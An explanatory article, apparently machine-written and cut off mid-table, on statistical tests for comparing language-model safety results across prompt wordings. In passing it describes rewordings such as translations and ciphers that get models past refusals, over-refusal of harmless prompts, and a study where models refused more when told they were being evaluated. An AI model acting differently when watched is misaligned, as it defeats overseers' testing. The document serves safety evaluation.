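# Statistical tests for comparing the safety of language models across many prompt wordings

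## What is measured and what a significance test says

Safety training teaches large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a phishing campaign or a weapon. Researchers check the result by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how often it helps. They use these counts to compare two models, one model before and after a change, or two ways of phrasing the same request. The comparison usually produces a pair of percentages, such as 12% unsafe answers against 8%. A statistical test helps judge whether a gap like that reflects a real difference or could easily have come from luck, for instance from which requests were in the set.

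Textbook tests assume many independent trials, like a series of coin tosses. A typical safety study instead puts each request in several wordings, sends the same prompts to every model, gets responses that can change from run to run, and relies on a judge that makes mistakes. These differences cause most of the difficulty in choosing a test.

### Requests, wordings, responses and labels

A request is what someone asks for, however they phrase it. A wording is one way of phrasing it, such as a paraphrase, a translation, a template or a fictional framing. A request in a particular wording is a prompt, the text the model receives. The model returns one or more responses, and a judge labels each response as safe, unsafe or refused. The judge can be a person but is more often a classifier or another language model, since reading thousands of responses by hand is slow and expensive. In other papers,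 "seed", "behaviour" and "item" generally mean a request, and "surface form", "mutation" and "prompt variant" mean a wording.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran a study of this kind. They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and put each in five wordings: the original English, a paraphrase made by machine translation out of English and back, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered all 1,850 prompts. For each of the 9,250 responses, the judge, a version of Claude, decided separately whether the model had refused and whether the response contained usable harmful content. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, built a bigger grid, with 440 requests and 20 further wordings of each, including slang, misspellings,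 ciphers and appeals to logic.

The extra wordings matter because a model that declines a request in one form may grant it in another. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, fulfilled 13.1% of harmful requests as originally written and 91.5% when they were rewritten in another style. This is an extreme case because the model is tiny and the higher figure is for the most effective of several styles. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the share of unsafe answers, averaged over the five models, ranged only from about 8% to 13% across wordings.

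### Four rates, and why refusals are not enough

The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful prompts that the judge labels as giving harmful help. When someone has written or altered the prompts to get past a model's refusals, the same quantity is called the attack success rate. For example, *SafeStart* (2026), which studies how refusals change when operators switch off parts of a model to save computation, divides the number of requests whose response the judge labels harmful by the total of 472.

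Other papers count differently, and the differences can be large. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss an earlier comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 0.89 and another 0.31. For the first attack, the experimenters drew 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and had the judge label it. For the second, they drew a single response. If a model gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. The two published rates therefore measure different things, and a significance test can't correct for that.

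The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines. A high rate is generally good when the prompts are harmful, but it is a fault, known as over-refusal, when they are harmless. Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *PsychoSafe* (2026), for example, uses XSTest, a public set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones built on the same templates.

The refusal rate alone is not a good safety score, because a model that refused everything would rank first. The index that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), therefore combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Frequent refusals also don't guarantee that a model refuses the right prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found one, Airavata, that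 refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

Even on harmful prompts alone, the refusal rate and the unsafe rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can respond without refusing or helping. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original English prompts and was unsafe on 14.9%. On the Chinese translations, it refused fewer (58.6%) but was also unsafe on fewer (7.8%). Translation therefore made the model look more dangerous by refusal rate but safer by unsafe rate. At least a third of the Chinese responses must have been neither refusals nor usable help.

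The judge therefore has to assess content, not tone. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilling the request whenever it gives substantial direct help, even if it opens with an apology and a refusal. Their scheme has only two categories, so a response that begins "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal.

### Two invented models

Suppose researchers send 200 harmful requests, each in five wordings, to two models, A and B, and collect one response per prompt from each model. The numbers are invented, but 200 requests is an ordinary size. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

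| Judge's labels | Original wording only | All five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Both models unsafe | 8 | 40 |
| Only A unsafe | 16 | 80 |
| Only B unsafe | 6 | 40 |
| Neither unsafe | 170 | 840 |
| Prompts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe rate of A | 12% | 12% |
| Unsafe rate of B | 7% | 8% |

The models disagreed on 120 of the 1,000 prompts, or 12%. A gave 120 unsafe answers and B gave 80, which is enough to describe what happened. A significance test becomes relevant when someone wants to claim that A is less safe than B on requests like these in general.

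That step requires an assumption about where the requests came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The true unsafe rate is then the model's rate over that whole population, and the observed 12% is an estimate of it. The assumption isn't strictly true, because the people who compile safety benchmarks choose their requests rather than sampling them at random. Xie and colleagues, for instance, deliberately wrote or collected exactly ten requests for each of 44 topics. But without some assumption of this kind, it isn't clear what "by chance" would mean.

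### What the calculation gives

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to sampling. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts the estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88 / 1000}$, or 1.0 percentage points, for model A and 0.9 points for model B. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 1.3 points.

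The simplest 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the observed 4-point gap between A and B, the interval is 1.4 to 6.6 points. The "95%" describes the method. If many research teams repeated the study with fresh requests and all the assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, nearly always that A and B have the same true unsafe rate. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. The observed gap is 3.0 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.003. If A and B were equally safe, and each model's results behaved like 1,000 independent coin tosses, about three studies in a thousand would show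 a gap of 4 points or more in either direction.

By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below a threshold they fixed beforehand, usually 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no true difference exists. With a threshold of 0.05, and with all the assumptions in order, a test of two equally safe models produces one about 5% of the time. A false negative is the opposite mistake, a real difference that the test fails to flag, and its probability depends on the size of the difference and the amount of data. (Papers on judges use the same two terms for labelling mistakes, such as a safe response labelled unsafe. That is a separate matter.)

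The same calculation on the original wording alone gives a gap of 5 points, a standard error of 2.9, a confidence interval from −0.7 to 10.7 and a p-value of 0.09. This gap is larger than the previous one but, unlike it, is not statistically significant, because it is based on a fifth as many prompts.

### How people misread it

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of these quantities. People with training also make these errors. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one of those studies, 80% of the people who taught research methods gave at least one wrong answer to six true-or-false questions about a significant result.

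The most common mistake is to read a p-value of 0.003 as a 0.3% chance that A and B are equally safe, or that luck alone produced the gap. The calculation assumes that they are equally safe, so its result can't be the probability that they are. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how plausible a difference was before anyone saw the data. For the same reason, it is wrong to say that the particular interval from 1.4 to 6.6 has a 95% chance of containing the true gap. The p-value is also not the probability that a repeat of the study would succeed.

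A large p-value is not evidence of equality either. The p-value of 0.09 on the original wording is compatible with no difference, but the interval also includes a gap of 10 points, which most people would want to know about. This mistake also appears in published safety research. Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and unsafe answers, with a p-value of 0.89, and concluded that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability. With only 21 models, though, a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.41, so the result doesn't show that the two failings are unrelated. Their individual examples do show that a model can have one failing without the other.

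Significance also has little to do with importance. If A were unsafe on 8.4% of 100,000 independent prompts and B on 8.0% of another 100,000, the p-value would be about 0.001, but hardly anyone would choose between the models over a gap of 0.4 points. Two results also don't necessarily conflict when their p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05. The p-values of 0.09 and 0.003 come from estimated gaps of 5 and 4 points, which agree closely. The size of the gap and its confidence interval are nearly always more useful than whether the result is significant.

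Probably the most important misreading for safety comparisons, though a less famous one, is that a p-value tests only the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues stress that it tests all the assumptions behind it, including the null hypothesis. A very small p-value means that the data would be surprising if all of those assumptions were true, but it does not show which one is false. The 0.003 for A and B might be small because the models differ, or because their results were not 1,000 independent trials each.

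### Why 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 independent trials

The calculation above goes wrong, or could, in the following ways:

- Both models answered the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, so a formula for two unrelated samples usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference.
- The five wordings of one request tend to get similar results, so 1,000 prompts carry less information than 1,000 unrelated requests would, and the formula understates the uncertainty.
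- A single response is one draw from a model that might answer differently next time; in *SafeStart*, rerunning unchanged models with the prompts in a new order shifted the count of harmful responses by up to 2.75 percentage points.
- The judge mislabels some responses, and if it does so more often for one model than for the other, two equally safe models will appear to differ.
- Studies seldom stop at one comparison, and 20 tests at the 0.05 threshold will produce one false positive on average even if none of the 20 differences is real.

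## Confidence intervals for a single rate, especially near zero

Even with unrelated requests, one response to each and a judge that makes no mistakes, the interval formula from the previous section breaks down when a model almost never fails. For $x$ unsafe answers to $n$ requests, with observed rate $\hat p = x/n$, the formula is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

Suppose a third invented model, C, gives no unsafe answers to the 200 requests in their original wording. Then $\hat p$ is 0, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean that 200 safe answers prove C never gives harmful help.

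Statisticians call this the Wald interval, or the normal approximation, because it approximates the distribution of sampling errors with a symmetrical bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the approximation becomes accurate for any fixed rate as $n$ grows. But when a test yields only a handful of unsafe answers, the errors are lopsided, since the count can't fall below zero but can easily be twice its average. With one unsafe answer in 200, the formula gives −0.5% to 1.5%. A negative rate is impossible, but the more serious problem is that the upper end is too low.

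Safety studies often report rates near zero. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports over-refusal rates of 2.0% and 0.8% for two untrained baseline models on XSTest, and notes that its code produces no confidence intervals. If those are shares of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, they correspond to five and two refusals.

### Three intervals that work near zero

Edwin Wilson proposed the first alternative in 1927. The Wald interval estimates the standard error from the observed rate, which is what goes wrong at zero. Wilson's interval instead goes through the possible true rates $p$ and keeps each one that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that $p$ itself implies:

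$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Solving this for $p$ gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With no unsafe answers, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which for model C is 3.84/203.84, or 1.9%. The midpoint of the interval is somewhat closer to 50% than the observed rate is. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, point out that adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using the ordinary formula gives nearly the same midpoint.

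The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, avoids the bell curve altogether and uses the exact probabilities of each count. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a result of $x$ or fewer unsafe answers would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ or more would have that probability:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

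For $x = 0$, the lower limit is 0 and the first equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = 0.025$. For model C this gives an upper limit of 1.8%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the test. The convenient choice for a rate is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. After $x$ unsafe answers in $n$, the updated curve, or posterior, is

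$$\text{Beta}(a + x,\; b + n - x)$$

The 95% interval runs from the point with 2.5% of the posterior below it to the point with 2.5% above it. Setting $a = b = 1$ makes every rate equally plausible beforehand, and the upper limit for model C is again 1.8%. Setting $a = b = 0.5$, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0% and 100% and lowers the limit to 1.2%, a visible difference because there are so few failures.

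*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the second prior in a test of GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts, citing a weak expectation that the model refuses any particular prompt almost always or almost never. That is sensible for individual prompts, but it doesn't by itself justify the same prior for a model's overall unsafe rate.

| Method (95%, limits in %) | 0 unsafe in 200 (C) | 1 unsafe in 200 | 14 unsafe in 200 (B) |
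|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 3.5 to 10.5 |
| Wilson | 0 to 1.9 | 0.09 to 2.8 | 4.2 to 11.4 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 1.8 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 3.9 to 11.5 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.01 to 1.8 | 0.12 to 2.7 | 4.2 to 11.4 |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0 to 1.2 | 0.05 to 2.3 | 4.1 to 11.2 |

The Bayesian calculation requires a prior. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the resulting 95% interval, which is how people wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals. The calculation can also give the probability that one model is less safe than another. With uniform priors, and treating the two sets of results as separate samples, the probability that A has a higher unsafe rate than B on the original wording is about 95%.

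### What 0 unsafe answers in 200 shows

If the true unsafe rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no unsafe responses in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$, the "rule of three". For model C, this is 3/200, or 1.5%. The Clopper-Pearson limit is higher, at 1.8%, because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, while the one-sided rule of three allows 5%. Either limit is legitimate, but researchers should choose one before they see the result and report which they used.

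The same formula gives a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% a 13% chance of passing all 200 requests. The chance rises to 82% at a rate of 0.1% and 98% at 0.01%. Model C's result is therefore fairly good evidence against an unsafe rate of 2% or more, but it barely helps distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. Across a million such requests, those rates would produce on average 1,000 unsafe answers and one, respectively. Lowering the one-sided upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent requests without a failure.

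The ceiling also applies only to requests like those in the test, worded the same way. Someone trying to misuse a model looks for requests that work rather than picking them at random. A clean result on all five wordings would not lower C's ceiling to 3/1,000, because the 1,000 prompts are correlated and need clustered intervals.

A model with an overall rate of 1% might always give unsafe answers to 1% of requests and never to the rest, or it might have a 1% chance of giving an unsafe answer to any request. Sampling one response per request can't distinguish these cases, and in the second a persistent user would eventually get an unsafe answer to almost anything.

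### How often the intervals contain the true rate

The coverage of an interval method is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true rate. With 200 requests and a true unsafe rate of 0.5%, 37% of studies would have no unsafe answers. In those studies the Wald interval is 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage is only 63%. Wilson's interval has 92% coverage, and Clopper-Pearson has 98%.

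The Wald interval's coverage generally improves with more trials, but adding a single trial can sharply reduce it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% with 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% with 592. With the extra trial, the upper end of the interval for a single failure falls just below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate in every study with exactly one failure.

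Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran the best-known experiments on confidence intervals for language model tests, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* ("CLT" is the central limit theorem). They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

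At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the observed data, also had coverage below 95%. If every observed answer is safe, so is every redrawn one, and the interval again has zero width. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to 95% at all four sample sizes. Clopper-Pearson coverage was never below 95%, but the intervals were wider than necessary.

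These simulations drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which gives an advantage to a Bayesian method with a uniform prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by generating rates from other distributions, including one centred on about 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small data sets, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the data grew.

The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all rates from 0% to 100%, and coverage is worst at the rates where safety results fall. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated twelve fixed rates between 2% and 98% on samples of up to 100. The Wald interval's coverage averaged 83% and fell to 17% for the worst combination of rate and sample size. Wilson's interval averaged 95% and never fell below 91%, and Arawjo recommends it for single rates.

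Wilson's interval also has poor coverage at some extremely low rates. Agresti and Coull found that with 100 trials its coverage drops to about 84% at a true rate near 0.2%. With 200 requests, the drop occurs just below 0.09%. At these rates, a single unsafe answer puts the lower limit above the true rate. These misses are less worrying for safety work because they overstate the danger, whereas the Wald interval's misses at low rates mostly understate it. Anyone who needs guaranteed coverage, for instance to certify that a rate is below some limit, can use the slightly wider Clopper-Pearson interval.

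### The dispute over the normal approximation

Miller recommends the normal approximation. He argues that the central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance, provided there are many questions, so he considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. If two developers each publish a rate and a standard error, anyone can use the approximation to test the difference, even if the developers used different questions. The approach also extends to paired and clustered data.

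Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They object that many benchmarks are much smaller and that researchers often split large ones into parts. SORRY-Bench, for example, has only ten requests per topic, so a model that gives no unsafe answers on a topic still has a Wilson upper limit of 28% for its unsafe-answer rate there. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, saying that it depends too much on the case.

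With 1,000 independent prompts and a rate between 10% and 90%, the choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals makes little difference, since their limits differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Near zero, however, 1,000 prompts may not be enough for the Wald interval to be accurate. At a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that its coverage was only 85% with 954 trials and 90% with 1,876. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, but he derives that figure from the size of difference a test should detect.

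Textbooks often say instead that the expected numbers of successes and failures should both be at least 5 or 10. This rule is better, but Brown and colleagues proved that even with a minimum of 10, coverage can fall to 92.6% or lower no matter how large the sample is. There is little reason to take that risk when reporting a single rate, because Wilson's interval requires only the same two numbers and standard software computes it.

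### Why overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. Arawjo lists this among common practices that don't answer the question. On the original wording, the Wilson intervals are 8.2% to 17.2% for A and 4.2% to 11.4% for B. These overlap, but the interval for the difference, calculated earlier, extends to 10.7 points.

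Two models' intervals can overlap when the difference between them is statistically significant. If B had given 11 unsafe answers instead of 14, its interval would have been 3.1% to 9.6%, which still overlaps with A's, but the gap would have been 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 12.0 and a p-value of 0.02. This happens because the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two models' standard errors. If both models have the same standard error, their separate Wald intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.9 times that standard error, but a gap of 2.8 times is significant at the 0.05 level. The comparison should therefore use an interval for the difference, and because A and B answered the same requests, it should be an interval for paired differences.

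A claim of equality needs a stated margin. *SafeStart* counts a change as equivalent to zero only if its 90% interval lies entirely within 3 percentage points of zero. The difference between A and B fails that test because its 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 9.8 points.

A difference of 3 points is large, however, when the rates are near zero. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 harmless prompts and SafeMoE-XL refused 1.86%. If the samples are treated as independent, the rates differ by 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from about −0.4 to 1.5. The 3-point rule would count the two models as equivalent, even though the data are consistent with SafeMoE-XL refusing harmless prompts more than twice as often as Mistral-7B.

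## Paired tests for two models on the same prompts

Some requests draw unsafe answers more easily than others, whichever model receives them. On the original wording, A and B both failed on eight of the 200 requests. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on fewer than two (0.12 × 0.07 × 200 ≈ 1.7).

Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Much of the random variation in a safety study comes from which requests are in the set. A set with unusually many tricky requests raises both models' unsafe rates, and subtracting one rate from the other cancels most of the shared increase.

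### The standard error of a paired difference

For each request $i$, let $s_{A,i}$ be 1 if A's response is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Define $s_{B,i}$ in the same way for B, and take the difference $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$. The average of the $d_i$ over all $n$ requests is the gap between the two unsafe rates. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

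The covariance term is positive when the models tend to fail on the same requests, and the formula for two unrelated samples omits it. Miller explains the covariance by splitting each score into the model's average result on that request and the random variation of a single response around that average. The random parts of the two models' responses are unrelated, so the covariance comes entirely from the averages and reflects how far the same requests are hard for both models.

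With the two separate standard errors and the correlation $r$ between the models' scores, the same formula reads

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example of this case gives a reduction of one third, which looks like a slip, since his formula gives one half. If the correlation is negative, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still correct to use the paired one.

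Labels of 0 and 1 allow a shortcut. The difference $d_i$ is 1 when only A is unsafe, −1 when only B is, and 0 when the labels match. If $b$ requests are of the first kind and $c$ of the second, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2$$

For the original wording, $b$ is 16 and $c$ is 6, so the variance is 0.11 − 0.0025, or 0.1075. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the unpaired calculation. The 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from 0.5 to 9.5 points and no longer includes zero. This improvement comes from a correlation of 0.38, which is not especially high. The researchers would need about 318 requests for each model to get the same precision from two separate sets of requests.

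Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two models are nearly the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, test whether cheaper-to-run versions of a model are less accurate than the original. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, which does part of its computation in a less precise number format, scored 0.79 percentage points lower than the original on 25,282 benchmark questions. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the drop is about four standard errors. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.44 points, and the drop would be less than two standard errors.

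Two published unsafe rates are not enough for this calculation. If one model gave 24 unsafe answers and the other gave 14, the number of prompts on which both were unsafe could be anywhere from 0 to 14. The chi-square test described below would give a p-value of 0.10 if there were no such prompts and 0.002 if there were 14. Miller therefore recommends that technical reports include the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models.

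### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no data in 1947. It starts from a table that cross-classifies the requests, here with refusals counted as safe:

| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| A safe | 6 | 170 | 176 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

A's unsafe rate is (8 + 16)/200 and B's is (8 + 6)/200. The 8 joint failures and 170 joint successes affect both rates equally, so the rates differ only because of the 16 requests on which only A failed and the 6 on which only B failed. These 22 requests are the discordant pairs. If the true unsafe rates are equal, the failure in a discordant pair is equally likely to be A's or B's. The test therefore calculates how likely 22 tosses of a fair coin are to give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6.

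A large number of discordant pairs is not in itself evidence of a difference. When Kübler and colleagues reran the unchanged Llama model with the same command, 331 answers switched between right and wrong, 163 for the worse and 168 for the better. Two of the cheaper versions each changed about 9% of results. In one, 1,095 changed for the worse and 1,106 for the better. In the other, the version with the 0.79-point drop, 1,241 changed for the worse and 1,042 for the better, which gives a p-value of about 0.00002.

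McNemar's original version compares

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For A and B the statistic is 100/22, or 4.5. Some textbooks add a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring it.

The exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. With $c$ as the smaller count, the two-sided p-value is

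$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Because the counts are whole numbers, the exact p-value can take only certain values, so the test usually produces false positives less often than its threshold allows. The mid-p version compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed split in each tail, which means subtracting $\binom{b+c}{c}/2^{b+c}$, here 0.018, from the exact p-value.

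| Test on the original wording | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unpaired comparison of two rates | 0.088 |
| McNemar, chi-square | 0.033 |
| McNemar, chi-square with continuity correction | 0.055 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.052 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.035 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a threshold of 0.05, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The chi-square test's rate averaged 4.3% and rose above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario. They recommend the mid-p test, or the chi-square test if rates slightly above the threshold are acceptable, and advise against the exact and continuity-corrected versions because they miss too many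 real differences.

One of their medical examples, with 161 patients, has the same discordant counts as A and B, 16 and 6. Its four McNemar p-values are identical to those above, despite the different number of pairs, because the formulas use only the discordant pairs.

The same 22 disagreements are therefore significant under two versions of the test and not under the other two. If the judge had labelled one of A's 16 lone failures as safe, the mid-p value would have been 0.052 instead of 0.035. One extra request on which only A failed would have moved the exact p-value from 0.052 to 0.035. A conclusion about the safety of two models should not depend on such small differences. Researchers should choose a version before they see the labels, and should treat both 0.033 and 0.052 as moderate evidence that A is less safe, by an amount that could be half a point or nine points. If they also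 publish the counts of 16 and 6, readers can run whichever version they prefer.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test because they want to detect only versions that are worse than the original. A one-sided test halves the p-value, to 0.026 for A and B, but is legitimate only if the researchers chose the direction in advance.

The paired interval has zero width if the two models never disagree. The Wald interval for a single rate has the same fault. Statistical software offers score intervals for paired differences that work better when there are few discordant pairs.

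All of this assumes one prompt per request. With all five wordings included, the discordant counts are 80 and 40, and the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.0003, but the test assumes that the wordings of a request are independent.

### One model under several wordings

McNemar's test works equally well for comparing one model under two wordings, or before and after a change in training. Cochran's Q extends the test to three or more conditions. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses Cochran's Q to compare refusals by successive versions of Claude Opus, treating each prompt as a block so that the versions are compared on the same prompt.

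Suppose a model answers each request in $k$ wordings. Let $G_j$ be the number of unsafe answers in wording $j$, and let $L_i$ be the number of wordings in which request $i$ drew an unsafe answer. Then

$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left[k\sum_j G_j^2 - \left(\sum_j G_j\right)^2\right]}{\sum_i L_i(k - L_i)}$$

If the true unsafe rate is the same in every wording, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. If a request gets the same label in every wording, $L_i$ is 0 or $k$ and the request adds nothing to the denominator, just as concordant pairs add nothing to McNemar's test. With two wordings, the formula reduces to McNemar's chi-square.

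Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They sent 199 harmful prompts to four models in English and five Indian languages, each time after one of five introductory notes. One note only described the model as a helpful assistant, while another added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. They ran Cochran's Q across the five notes for each of the 24 combinations of model and language, and McNemar's test on selected pairs of notes.

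Their results for Google's Gemma-3-27B show how much the balance of discordant pairs matters. In Kannada, the evaluation note raised the refusal rate by 5.0 points, the same as the gap between A and B, on almost the same number of prompts. But here the model refused 10 prompts only with the note and none only without it, and the p-value was 0.006 after correction for 24 such tests. In Telugu, the counts were 9 and 4, so the refusal rate rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 6.0 and a corrected p-value of 0.27.

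A significant Q means that at least one condition has a different rate, without identifying which one, so researchers follow it with pairwise tests. Q tests whether the totals are equal, so a small Q is little evidence that a model responds consistently to each request across wordings. If a model gives 20 unsafe answers in every wording, but to a different 20 requests each time, all the $G_j$ are equal and Q is zero, even though the wording determines which requests get unsafe answers. The test also covers only the wordings in the study, and a claim about wordings in general needs a different analysis.

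### Averages and graded scores

McNemar's test requires a yes-or-no label, but researchers often have a finer measure for each request, such as the share of five wordings that drew an unsafe answer, or a harm score from 1 to 5. The sign-flip permutation test works with any such number. If the two models are interchangeable, the difference $d_i$ between their results on each request could as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the average difference each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

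For yes-or-no labels, this test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test. A and B's 22 discordant pairs have $2^{22}$ possible sign patterns, about 4.2 million. Of these, 220,112 (5.2%) give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 in either direction. Kübler and colleagues found that their permutation test gave nearly the same p-values as McNemar's on right-or-wrong scores. For graded scores, they recommend the permutation test over reducing the scores to two categories, which loses information.

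The paired t-test uses the same differences but replaces the random flips with a formula. It divides the average difference by $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$, and compares the result with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, follows the usual practice of using exact McNemar tests for right-or-wrong outcomes and paired t-tests for continuous scores per sentence. With several wordings per request, a researcher can average each model's results over the wordings and run the t-test on the 200 differences, one per request, so that the test doesn't treat 1,000 correlated prompts as independent.

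The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the zero differences, ranks the rest by size, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Researchers often choose it because their data don't follow a bell curve. But it doesn't test the difference between two unsafe rates, and it can favor the model with the higher rate. Suppose A fails in all five wordings of 10 requests where B never fails, and B fails in one wording of each of 30 requests where A never fails. On these 40 requests, A fails 50 times and B fails 30 times. But A's 10 large differences have a total rank of 355 and B's 30 small ones have a total of 465, so B looks less safe on this test.

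| Test | Data for each request | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
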